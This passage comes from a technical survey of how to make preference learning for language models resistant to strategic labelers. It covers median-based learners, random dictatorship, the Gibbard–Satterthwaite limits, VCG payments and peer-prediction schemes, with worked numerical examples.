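If the learner knew every reported parameter exactly and the box assumption held, the Pessimistic Median would be strategyproof. The learner has to estimate the parameters from a limited number of labels, so a small incentive to exaggerate remains.

Suppose one feature runs from −1 to 1, the compared outputs differ by 1 on it, and a labeler with a weight of 0.1 has the deciding vote. If this labeler answers honestly, they favor the output with more of the feature about 52.5% of the time. With 100 labels, there is a 27% chance that they favor it less than half the time. The fitted weight then has the wrong sign, the learner sets the feature to −1 instead of 1, and the labeler loses 0.2. A labeler who fakes certainty removes that risk. The gain is small because the sign is likely to be wrong only when the weight is close to zero, and the loss from a wrong sign is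 then small too. Ignoring the confidence sets, a deciding labeler can gain at most about 0.68/√n, where n is the number of labels each labeler gives, which is 0.068 with 100 labels and 0.034 with 400.

The learner's cautious choice of policy gives labelers a second reason to exaggerate. Suppose three labelers have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5 on one feature, and the learner estimates each weight exactly, with a confidence set extending 0.35 on either side. The candidate medians run from −0.05 to 0.65. Because the median could have either sign, the learner leaves the feature at 0. If the second labeler answers as though their weight were 0.6, the lowest candidate median becomes 0.05, the learner raises the feature to 1, and that labeler gains 0.3.

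Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration cannot make the policy worse, because it only protects the sign of a true preference. The argument holds only where the median and average weights have the same sign. In the example, the three weights average 0.07, so more of the feature raises average welfare and the exaggeration helps. But if the third labeler's weight is −1, the average is −0.1, and the same exaggeration lowers average welfare from 0 to −0.1. The paper's welfare bound includes a separate term for the difference between the median and the average.

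Their theorem limits the total gain from lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the incentive slack for labeler i satisfies

$$\eta_i \le \text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_{\pi} \sqrt{z_\pi^\top\, \Sigma_i^{-1} z_\pi}$$

where d is the number of features and k the number of labelers. The matrix Σ_i records how much the outputs that labeler i compared differed from one another in each direction of the feature space. Since n is under the square root, halving the slack takes four times as many labels.

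The coverage coefficient κ_i is large if some policy the learner might choose depends on a feature that the labeler's comparisons reveal little about. Suppose two features each run from −1 to 1. If the compared outputs differ by 1 on both, independently, κ_i is about 1.4. If they differ by only 0.1 on the second feature, κ_i is about 10, and the labeler has to give about fifty times as many labels for the same slack. Labelers can't influence κ_i because it depends on the questions rather than the answers, so a developer can compute it in advance and lower it by choosing better questions.

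The maximum is over all policies because a lie, combined with the other labelers' reports, might lead the learner to almost any policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee needs less coverage. If honesty only has to be a labeler's best choice when everyone else is honest, it is enough for the data to cover the policy that honest reports would produce.

For large models the bound is too loose to be useful. With 1,000 labelers, reward parameters and feature vectors of length at most 1, a box with equal sides, and δ = 0.01, κ_i is at least √d/2, and the flattest part of the logistic curve adds a factor of about 5. Even if the remaining constant were 1, reducing the slack to 0.1 would take about 140,000 labels per labeler when there are 10 features, and about 650 million when there are 1,000. The real gain from lying may be far smaller, as the example with one feature suggests,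 but nobody has measured it. The preprint of March 2025 contains no experiments, and Kleine Buening and colleagues give no procedure for computing the worst case over the set of medians.

The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version describes the same algorithm with the same two guarantees, approximate strategyproofness and convergence to the best policy as labelers and samples increase. The main changes are that it describes the damage from one strategic labeler in stronger terms and adds that the performance loss from strict strategyproofness is a worst-case result.

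### A menu for each labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the learner receives each labeler's reward parameter directly instead of estimating it. They characterize strategyproof rules by adapting a result that Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg published in 1990. A rule is strategyproof if and only if, for each labeler, the other labelers' reports determine a menu of possible results and the rule picks the one that the labeler's own report ranks highest.

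In the vote on detail, the person who wants 6 votes alongside ten others, whose votes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. This person can move the median anywhere from 4 to 5 by changing their own vote, so that range is their menu. The best item on it for them is 5, which an honest vote already delivers. Under the trimmed mean, the menu runs from 4.44 to 5.33. The best item is 5.33, but an honest vote gives 5, so the trimmed mean fails the test.

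A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each labeler the best item on a menu that their own report cannot change. If a rule does this, no lie can get the labeler anything better. Conversely, if a rule is strategyproof, the menu is the set of results the labeler could get by some report, and an honest report must get them the best one.

A strategyproof rule is hard to find because its single outcome must be the best item on every labeler's menu. The menu result can be used to test a proposed rule, but it does not show how to construct one. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, explicitly describing all strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem, even when the rule only has to choose lotteries over a short list of options. They therefore work out two designs that are known to pass the test.

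### Voting question by question

One design holds a separate vote on each choice between two outputs. The learner uses each labeler's reported reward parameter to work out which output that labeler prefers, and counts this as one vote however strong the preference is. A formula fixed in advance turns the votes into the probability of producing each output. An extra vote for an output must never make it less likely, and an output that gets every vote must be produced with certainty.

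Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this form is strategyproof. A labeler's total reward is a sum over questions, and their vote on one question doesn't affect the others. On each question, a false vote can only raise the probability of the output they like less. Under pooled training, labeler 1 could help A by falsely voting for C and D over B. Under this design, those votes don't help A because they affect only the system's choices between B and C and between B and D.

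The formula can differ from question to question. A developer could settle questions of style by simple majority and require 80% of the votes before the assistant departs from a cautious answer to a medical question. Both formulas meet the conditions, so the combined rule is strategyproof.

### Following a labeler drawn at random

The other design is a random dictatorship, in which the system draws a labeler at random and answers as that labeler would want. It can draw once and keep that labeler permanently, or draw again for each question, and every labeler's expected reward is the same either way. As with the copying rule behind pooled training, a false report can only give its author a worse result. This holds even if labelers don't know their chances of selection, but the developer has to fix those chances before the reports arrive.

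A literal implementation of random dictatorship would need a separately fitted model, or at least separate add-on weights, for every labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace them all. For example, with one question and three labelers, two of whom prefer A, the dictatorship produces A two thirds of the time, and so does a Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69.

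With many questions, one set of feature weights usually can't match the dictatorship's probability on every question, but it can match every labeler's average reward. Suppose labeler 1 values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, labeler 2 values them at 0, 2 and 1, and labeler 3 values them at 1, 0 and 2. Two labelers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can agree with the majority on all three questions. If the three questions are equally common, the replacement model gives all three outputs the same score and chooses between them with equal probability. Each labeler's average reward is then 1, the same as under the random dictatorship.

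The proof uses a vector that Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's impact. It is the average, across questions, of the feature difference between the two outputs, weighted by the model's probability of choosing the first output minus one half. As in the analysis of pooled training, this vector determines every labeler's average reward, so two systems with the same impact are equally good for each labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can achieve any impact in the interior of the feasible set and come arbitrarily close to any on the boundary. For example, if there is only one question and the vote is unanimous, the impact is on the boundary, because no finite reward gap makes the model certain to choose an output. The same method compiles the results of question-by-question voting into a single model.

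The compiled model is strategyproof only if the developer knows how often each question comes up in use and the model answers with its Bradley–Terry probabilities. As with pooled training, the guarantee fails if the model always gives the higher-scoring output. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that the result is exact only if training leaves the features unchanged and adjusts the weights on top of them. Because they assume exact preferences, a learner that infers votes from a limited number of labels has the same problem as the Pessimistic Median. A labeler with a weak preference on a question may be given a vote on the wrong side, and can prevent this by faking certainty.

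Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the compiled dictatorship to existing data on human choices in four areas: kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models (2,387 people). When people's choices were nearly free of randomness, rewards varied less from person to person under the dictatorship than under the other rules tested. But some of the 2,387 people did worse under it than they would have under a model that answered at random. The study treated the recorded choices as honest, so it measured who gains and loses under each rule but did not test whether people would answer truthfully.

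### What happens to strength of preference

All three designs discard the strength of each labeler's preferences. When the fits are exact, the Pessimistic Median depends on the sign of each median weight. Voting question by question counts only which side each labeler favors. A random dictatorship chooses the favorite output of the labeler it draws, however much they value it.

Suppose three labelers face three yes-or-no questions. Labeler 1 wants "yes" on question 1 and values it at 5, while the other two want "no" and each value it at 1. Questions 2 and 3 follow the same pattern for labelers 2 and 3. Each question is a separate feature, so the box assumption holds. Since the example is symmetric, all three labelers get the same total reward under each rule.

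| Rule | Answers | Each labeler's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | "yes" to all three | 5 |
| Median of the weights | "no" to all three | 2 |
| Majority vote on each question | "no" to all three | 2 |
| Random dictatorship, equal chances | "yes" a third of the time | 3 |

Every labeler would prefer the first row, because each would give up the two questions they care little about in return for the one they care about a lot. None of the three designs lets them make that trade. Averaging achieves it by treating a reported 5 as true, but this also lets a labeler exploit it. If labeler 1 claims to value "no" at 5 on questions 2 and 3, the reported total for "no" on each of those questions is 6, against 5 for "yes". The learner answers "no" to both, and labeler 1's reward rises from 5 to 7, while labelers 2 and 3 get 1 each. If all three labelers exaggerate this way, "no"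 has a reported total of 10 against 5 on every question, and each labeler gets 2, the same as under the majority vote.

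## What strategyproofness costs in welfare

In the example with three yes-or-no questions, the strategyproof rules gave each labeler a reward of 2 or 3, while averaging honest reports gave 5. The loss can be much larger, and a theorem about elections shows that a better-designed rule cannot always avoid it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (Gibbard 1973, Satterthwaite 1975) concerns elections in which each voter ranks the candidates and a deterministic rule picks one winner. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favorite always wins.

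With two candidates, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the candidate you like less can never help you. With three or more, voters can also lie about candidates they don't expect to win, as labeler 1 did by claiming to prefer C and D to B. Under every rule that lets three or more candidates win, except a dictatorship, some voter gains by lying for at least one set of rankings. This theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking. It doesn't apply to the median vote on detail because preferences there follow a scale, so nobody whose favorite setting is 6 prefers 4 to 5.

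Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it amounts to a lottery over rules that each either depend on one voter's ranking alone or choose between two candidates fixed in advance. Random dictatorship is such a lottery, with one dictatorship for each voter.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these results to preference learning by treating labelers as voters and outputs as candidates. They give each output its own feature, so a reward parameter can represent any preferences. A strategyproof learner then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, and the theorem restricts it in the same way.

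### Ten labelers with a shared second choice

Suppose ten labelers share a system that can produce eleven outputs. Each labeler has a different favorite, worth 1 to them, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99. Each labeler values the other nine outputs at almost nothing, rounded to 0 in the figures below.

Always producing the shared second choice gives an average welfare of 0.99. A dictatorship produces one labeler's favorite, which is worth 1 to that labeler and 0 to the other nine, so the average is 0.1. Drawing the dictator at random also gives 0.1, because the other nine labelers still get nothing.

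A rule that chooses between two fixed outputs would do well if one of them were the labelers' shared second choice. But the developer has to fix the pair before seeing any reports. If any of 100 outputs could be the shared second choice, even a lottery over many pairs produces at least one of those 100 with a probability of 2% or less, and that output may be the shared second choice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same reasoning to k labelers instead of ten and conclude that a strategyproof learner achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. More labels don't help, because the argument already assumes the learner knows every reported reward exactly.

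In this example, nobody would gain by lying to a learner that averages reported rewards between 0 and 1. If labeler 1 claims that the shared second choice is worthless, that choice's average falls from 0.99 to 0.89, which is still far above the average of any other option. But under other preferences, labelers can gain by lying to the same learner, and a learner that removes the incentive to lie under all preferences loses most of the welfare in this example.

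The proof needs correcting for rules that use chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe Gibbard's extension as allowing only dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed outputs, but it also allows other rules that depend on a single labeler. One such rule draws a labeler at random and then flips a coin between that labeler's two favorite outputs. The labeler can't gain by lying, because an honest report already gives them the best possible pair. In the example, this rule produces the shared second choice half the time, for an average welfare of about 0.55.

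The limit returns if each labeler has many private favorites. Suppose a strategyproof rule draws a labeler, uses only their ranking and treats all outputs alike. A lower-ranked output then can't be more likely than a higher-ranked one, or the labeler would gain by swapping the two in their report. The output in 100th place therefore has a probability of at most 1%. If each of the ten labelers has 99 private favorites worth nearly 1, followed by the shared output, average welfare is at most about 0.11. Favoring certain outputs in advance doesn't help in the worst case, because the shared output may not be among them.

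This repair covers learners that use only rankings. The limit is less certain for rules that combine chance with reported strengths of preference.

For randomized rules, the limit also requires many possible outputs. With five outputs and no negative rewards, choosing one uniformly at random is strategyproof and achieves at least a fifth of the best welfare on average, however many labelers there are. This could matter for a system that picks from a short list, but an assistant that writes text has far more possible outputs than labelers.

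### The median's welfare bound

The Pessimistic Median avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the achievable feature averages form a box. In the example with ten labelers, a policy's average on each feature is its probability of producing the corresponding output. The eleven probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy can raise one only by lowering another. For these averages to form a box, some policy would have to produce all eleven outputs with certainty at the same time. Each average could then be set independently, so the learner could hold a separate vote on each output between more and less, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not restrict votes between two options.

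The median learner would choose the shared output here even without the box, because the median weight is 0.99 on that output and 0 on the rest. But without the box the learner is no longer strategyproof, as the example with detail and plain language showed.

With the box, and with honest labelers, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

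where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per labeler and c is a constant. The coefficient κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, taking the labeler for whom coverage is worst. The incentive guarantee, by contrast, needs coverage of every policy.

The first term is the welfare lost by using the median instead of the average, and the second is the loss from estimating each labeler's parameter from limited labels. With logarithms ignored and κ* set to 1, the second term is larger unless n exceeds k³, which is 1,000 labels each for ten labelers and a million each for a hundred. With fewer labels than that, recruiting more labelers can make the bound worse. At 1,000 labels each, the bound is tightest with about six labelers.

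The factor k in the second term probably overstates the error. The proof replaces the estimated parameters with the true ones, one labeler at a time, and adds up the k changes. But if every number in a list moves by at most 0.1, the median also moves by at most 0.1.

The first term has a more serious problem. It relies on a lemma that the median of randomly drawn labelers approaches their average as more labelers join, but the lemma assumes only that weights far from the average are rare, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of 0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. If the feature runs from −1 to 1, the learner sets it to 1, which gives an average welfare of −0.34. Setting it to −1 would give 0.34, so the learner loses 0.68 however many labelers and labels there are. The learner therefore converges to the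 best policy only if the median and the average of the population lead to the same choice, as they do, for instance, when weights are spread symmetrically around a nonzero average.

### What random dictatorship loses

Random dictatorship needs no box, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it has no worst-case welfare guarantee. However the developer sets each person's chance of being selected, for some preferences it achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people have a strong preference and most people have a weak one in the opposite direction.

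In the earlier screen reader example, one labeler needs B and the other nine slightly prefer A. Always producing B gives an average welfare of 1.2, and flipping a coin gives 1.05. A random dictatorship does worse than the coin, with an average of 0.93, because it produces A nine times in ten.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over a system that answers every question by coin flip, which is why their result looks harsher than the 1/k limit. If rewards are never negative and welfare is counted from zero, a random dictatorship with equal chances always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare, because each labeler has a 1/k chance of being the dictator and, as dictator, gets at least as much as under the best policy. This argument gives no lower bound when welfare is measured relative to the coin flip, because welfare can then be negative.

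The losses measured on the four datasets described earlier were more moderate. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a reward parameter to each person's choices, assumed the system would face the questions in each dataset, and weighted everyone equally. The table shows the share of the best possible gain over coin flips that is lost under a random dictatorship in which each person is equally likely to be the dictator. The majority margin is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side, averaged over questions. The last column shows how often a person's fitted preferences predicted their held-out choices.

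| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more divided. A margin of 0.66 means a typical split of 83 to 17, and a margin of 0.41 means about 70 to 30. On kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about which features should count in favor of an option but disagreed about how much they should count. The worst case occurs when a minority with strong preferences opposes a majority with weak ones, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not generally find this pattern in their data.

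The figures vary in reliability. The food donation data come from only 19 people. For trolley problems, the fitted probabilities predicted new choices worse than a constant guess of 50%, so the 41.8% is based on poorly estimated preferences.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the dictatorship. The benchmark is the best policy for people's true preferences, but a learner that averages reports finds that policy only if people report honestly. If they exaggerate, the averaging learner also falls short, but the study did not measure by how much.

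### Comparing the two prices

A corruption-robust learner loses less as the fraction ε of corrupted labels falls. In settings where Mandal and colleagues' bound on the loss grows like √ε, cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces the bound tenfold. Collecting more labels at the same ε doesn't remove the loss, but a developer can lower ε, for instance by vetting labelers. With no corruption and enough well-spread data, the learned policy comes arbitrarily close to the best one.

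The 1/k limit applies even if every label is honest and the learner knows every reward exactly, and it becomes more severe as the number of labelers grows.

Either guarantee can reduce welfare very little in cases where the other reduces it a lot. In the example with ten labelers, suppose an adversary rewrites every report from four of them, an ε of 0.4, to promote labeler 1's favorite. The total reported reward for that output rises to 5, but the shared second choice still has 5.94, so a learner that averages reports loses no welfare. A dictatorship gets a welfare of 0.1 instead of 0.99 even with no false reports. If all ten labelers want the same thing, always following labeler 1 is strategyproof and gives the best possible welfare, but an adversary who rewrites labeler 1's reports, an ε of 0.1, controls the system completely.

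The 1/k limit also depends on requiring exact strategyproofness. Suppose there are 1,000 labelers with the same pattern of preferences over 1,001 outputs. The system uses McSherry and Talwar's method and picks each output with probability proportional to e^(20r), where r is the output's average reported reward. One labeler can change any average by at most 0.001, so nobody can gain more than about 0.04 by lying. The system produces the shared second choice more than 99.9% of the time, and average welfare is 0.99, compared with 0.001 under a dictatorship. With only ten labelers, keeping the gain from lying below 0.04 means replacing the 20 with 0.2. The choice is then almost random, and average welfare is only about 0.2.

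## Paying labelers to tell the truth

A developer can keep the learner that averages reported rewards and charge labelers whose reports change its choice. Unlike the strategyproof rules above, this approach takes into account how strongly people feel.

### A charge for the loss to others

The standard charge is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists who published the ideas behind it between 1961 and 1973. Each person pays the loss that their report imposes on everyone else. If r_j is labeler j's reported reward and x̂ is the output the learner chooses, labeler i pays

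$$t_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(\hat x)$$

The first term is the most the others could have had without labeler i, and the second is what they get now.

For the three labelers from before, output A is worth 1 each to labelers 1 and 2, output B is worth 3 to labeler 3, and each labeler values the other output at 0. Honest reports total 2 for A and 3 for B, so the learner produces B. Without labeler 3, it would have produced A, which is worth 2 in total to the other two. Labeler 3 therefore pays 2, the value the others lose, and keeps a net gain of 1. Labelers 1 and 2 pay nothing because the learner would still produce B if either one were absent.

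| Reports | Output | Labeler 1's reward minus charge | Labeler 3's reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | B | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Labeler 1 claims that A is worth 3 | A | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 claims that B is worth only 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| Labelers 1 and 2 both claim that A is worth 3 | A | 1 | 0 |

No single labeler gains by lying. Labeler i's payoff is their own reward plus the others' reported rewards, minus a term that labeler i cannot affect. Labeler i therefore wants the learner to maximise the sum of their true reward and the others' reported rewards, and the learner does this when labeler i reports honestly.

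The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people may rank the results in any order. Here a result is an output together with a charge, and everyone prefers a smaller charge. In the example of ten labelers with a shared second choice, the learner produces that choice and nobody pays, since removing any one labeler wouldn't change the output.

The last row of the table shows a weakness. If labelers 1 and 2 both exaggerate, neither one's report changes the result by itself, so both get A without paying. One person with two accounts could do the same.

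### The proposals of 2024

Several papers brought this idea to language models in 2024. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company, and splits the cost among them. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without charges, a group that values every output, but some more than others, always gains by understating the value of its least favourite output.

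Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG payment by counting the drift penalty as part of what the others lose. With the usual penalty, and a provider that finds the ideal policy, the charge works out to

$$t_i = \frac{k}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_{-i}\big)$$

for k labelers who each count once. Here π̂₋ᵢ is the policy that the others' reports alone would produce, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The charge is therefore proportional to how far labeler i moved the policy by this measure, which grows roughly with the square of a small change.

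Suppose there are 1,000 labelers, β is 5, and the other 999 are evenly split between A and B. A labeler who values A at 1 more than B and reports this truthfully gains about 0.00125 in reward and is charged about half that. Claiming a gap of 2 doubles the gain but quadruples the charge, so the labeler nets nothing. Claiming a gap of 3 leaves the labeler worse off than staying silent.

Sun and colleagues show that, for this kind of training, any other truthful payment rule differs from theirs only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. A developer who wants to pay less can therefore change only that amount, not the incentives. The method does not extend to MaxMin-RLHF, because the reward of the worst-off labeler is not a sum over labelers.

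The main practical drawback is that π̂₋ᵢ requires one extra training run per group. The provider could reuse checkpoints from the main run, which loses the strict guarantee, or stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative charges. Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups, one valuing harmlessness and the other humor, and again with groups that valued different qualities in summaries. Before the charge, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or polarising its reward model. After the charge, honesty gave the best result in every case they report. They searched only a small set of blended models, tried only those two kinds of lie, and involved no people.

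In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) study advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's reply. They point out that VCG payments guarantee honesty only if the learner finds the exact best output, which is infeasible when outputs are texts. In the example above, if the learner overlooked B when reports were honest but found it when labeler 3 exaggerated, labeler 3 would gain 1 by lying.

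Their auction, MOSAIC, instead generates a limited set of candidate replies and picks one at random, favoring replies that advertisers value and that the original model would plausibly write. They derive payments directly for this random choice, so honesty is optimal for any set of candidates. In 1,250 runs, which mostly tested speed, about 20 candidates were enough to come close to their estimate of the ideal policy.

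Taking part in MOSAIC can also leave an advertiser with a net loss. An advertiser who stays out may lose too, because the reply can still favor a rival, whereas a bidder who stays out of an ordinary auction loses nothing. Soumalias and colleagues explain that no payment rule in this setting can be truthful, converge to the best policy, and guarantee every participant a non-negative result.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask each labeler for a probability distribution over answers instead of a single choice. They assume that each labeler wants the combined distribution to be close to their own, and they design charges that make it optimal for labelers to report their distributions honestly.

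### Charges computed from comparisons

These proposals require stated rewards, probabilities or access to each participant's own model instead of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues later used comparisons without payments. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with payments.

In their setting, a planner allocates resources among people whose costs are private and hard to put into numbers. The planner asks each person K comparisons, chosen to be as informative as possible, and fits a Bradley–Terry model with linear features to each person's answers separately. It then computes the allocation and the VCG payments as if the fitted costs were true. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more by lying than

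$$\eta = \tilde O\!\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K}}\right)$$

where d is the number of features. As with the Pessimistic Median, halving the slack takes four times as many comparisons. The payments remove the need for the achievable policies to form a box, and the result approaches the allocation with the lowest total cost instead of a median. The theorem requires K to exceed d(d+1)/2, which is 55 comparisons per person with 10 features and about 500,000 with 1,000.

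The theorem allows a person's cost to depend on the whole allocation, so in principle it covers a single output that everyone shares. In the experiment, simulated households say which of two changes to their heating or cooling they would mind less, and an operator pays them to shift 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity use. After 1,000 comparisons per household, the largest gain from misstating costs was 0.03 under VCG payments, compared with 0.22 when the operator paid each household its estimated cost. With few comparisons, some misstatements were still profitable under VCG.

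Using this method with people would require knowing how noisy their answers are, because comparisons measure preferences relative to that noise, while charges are in money. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows the conversion rate. Suppose a labeler values A at $1 more than B but answers as consistently as the model expects from someone with a $2 gap, and the others together prefer B by $1.50. The learner produces A and charges the labeler $1.50 for something worth $1 to them, so the labeler would do better to answer more randomly than they naturally would. A developer might estimate the rate by adding money to the options, for example by asking labelers to choose between A and B plus a dollar.

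### Paying for agreement

VCG charges don't require checking whether a report is true. Other payments depend on scoring each report against something else. If labelers predict an event, the developer can wait for the outcome and pay for accuracy. Preferences have no such outcome to check against, so some schemes, called peer prediction, score people's reports against one another.

The simplest version pays labelers for matching one another, which penalises honest minorities. In the screen reader example, nine labelers slightly prefer A and pick it 73% of the time, while the tenth needs B. Suppose the developer pays 10 cents each time a labeler's answer matches that of another labeler chosen at random. Over 100 comparisons, the tenth labeler earns about $2.70 by answering B and $7.30 by answering A. Unless they expect their labels to change the assistant, they do better by hiding their view.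 Dropping labelers who often disagree with the rest has the same effect.

Paying more for matches on rare answers can correct this. If 80% of people answer A, the developer could pay $1.25 for a match on A and $5 for a match on B. A supporter of B who expects 20% of the others to say B then earns $1 on average whether they answer A or B. If their own view leads them to expect 30% instead, they earn $1.50 on average by answering honestly and $0.88 by lying. The correction works only when people treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Labelers can also exploit it by all agreeing to answer B, which earns them $5 each.

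Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) note in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that peer prediction relies on such correlations. They know of no version that works for people who also care about the decision their reports influence, as users of a shared assistant do.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes rewarding labelers with influence instead of money, partly because billing is complicated. Each labeler states the probability that one answer is better than another. The system then observes which answer customers preferred and reduces each labeler's weight in proportion to their squared error. A labeler who wants the most weight does best by stating their true belief, and over time the system does nearly as well as if it had followed the most accurate labeler from the start.

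Reducing labelers' weights according to their squared error makes them honest about what customers prefer, which may differ from what they prefer themselves. Suppose a labeler prefers B but knows that 80% of customers prefer A. With five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan recommend reducing each labeler's weight every round by a fraction equal to about 12% of their squared error. If this labeler reports a 10% chance that A is better, their weight after 20 rounds is about 29% of what it would have been had they reported 80%.

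Their guarantee also depends on labelers wanting weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about the final policy. Labelers' goals matter even for the median, which Hao and Duan prove is not truthful in their setting, where labelers want the system to select their own report. Everyone ends up reporting the same number, which may have nothing to do with what anyone believes.

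### The payment needed grows with influence

If labelers care about the policy, a payment for accuracy has to outweigh what they can gain by changing it. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate how large this payment must be when reports can be checked against a later event. In their example, a city asks 20 experts for the probability of a severe flood and spends $30 million on flood barriers, plus $100 million times their average estimate. It sets aside $5 million to pay the experts for accuracy.

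Suppose one expert earns 0.1% of whatever the city spends. Overstating the probability by 0.06 raises spending by $300,000, which earns the expert $300 but reduces their expected accuracy payments by only $150. This overstatement maximizes the expert's net gain. Doubling the accuracy payments halves the best overstatement, but no finite budget eliminates it, because a small enough lie always gains the expert more than it costs. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that every payment rule leaves some distortion unless the decision ignores the reports.

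For decisions based on an average, their payment rule keeps the distortion below a constant times

$$\frac{\text{total outside stakes}}{\text{budget}} \cdot \frac{\alpha\,\ell^2}{m}$$

Here m is the number of experts, ℓ is how much the decision changes when the average moves from 0 to 1 (100 million in the example), and α caps influence, so that any report further than α from a reference value counts as if it were exactly α away. Cutting α to a quarter lets the city spend a quarter as much for the same bound, because moving a report further outside the band has no effect and the city can concentrate its payments on reports inside it. However, the decision no longer responds fully to an expert with strong evidence.

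Adding experts also lowers the budget needed for honesty, since m is in the denominator, but only if total stakes stay fixed. If every new expert also earns 0.1% of spending, the stakes grow as fast as m and the required budget stays the same. This applies to users of a shared assistant, because each of them has a stake in it. The bound LΔ gives the same result for a developer who pays labelers directly. If a thousand labelers each have a thousandth of the influence, each needs a payment on the order of L/1,000, for a total of about L.

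### Budgets, wealth and bribes

VCG payments rarely add up to zero. In the first example, the developer collects 2 from labeler 3, while labelers 1 and 2 get an output they don't want and no compensation. Splitting the money equally among the labelers would break the guarantee that truth-telling is optimal. Labeler 1 could then gain by claiming that A is worth 1.9. B would still win, but labeler 3's charge would rise to 2.9 and labeler 1's refund would rise from 0.67 to 0.97.

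A developer who doesn't want to charge anyone can pay each labeler a fixed amount minus the VCG charge. The charge never exceeds the largest difference an honest labeler sees between two outputs, which is 3 here, so a fixed payment of 3 always covers it. The developer then spends 7 in total to get an output worth only 1 more than the alternative. Free users could receive the same payment as a discount or extra usage, but this would also reward anyone who opens extra accounts.

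Differences in wealth are a harder problem, because all of these VCG schemes assume that a person's utility is their reward minus what they pay, so a dollar counts the same for everyone. In the college-admissions chatbot example, suppose nine wealthy applicants would each pay $20 to keep answers short, and one low-income student could pay at most $100 to learn about the Pell Grant. The learner leaves the grant out, although the student may gain thousands of dollars from the information. Even when a minority wins, it pays for the result. In the screen reader example, VCG produces B, and the person who needs it pays 9 while the other nine pay nothing.

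The developer could give each labeler the same number of credits to spend across many questions, so that a labeler who exaggerates on one question has fewer credits for the others. But the proof that VCG is truthful assumes that unspent money is worth something elsewhere. If unspent credits are worthless, a labeler loses nothing by spending all of them on the questions they care about most.

Misreporting for a bribe is easier to deter than misreporting out of self-interest, at least when reports can be checked. In the flood example, suppose a construction company earns 5% of the spending and offers an expert 0.01% of it. If the expert slightly overstates the risk and spending rises by about $30,000, the company earns an extra $1,500. But the bribe costs it at least $3,000, because the expert's share applies to all of the spending, which is $30 million or more. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate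 that a budget of $5 million for paying experts is enough to make every such bribe unprofitable with 20 experts, and $1 million is enough with 100. With a single expert it would take $100 million.

The calculation assumes that the company offers a share of the spending, so it doesn't cover a company that pays only for a particular report. VCG charges offer less protection. A briber who buys one labeler must also cover the charge for changing the result, but a briber who buys two can have both exaggerate so that neither pays a charge, as in the last row of the first table.

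## What incentive guarantees leave open, and rules that give both guarantees

Strategyproofness removes the incentive to lie for people who care about the policy in the way the model assumes. It doesn't limit the influence of someone who wants to wreck the system, doesn't read the answers or misunderstands the question.

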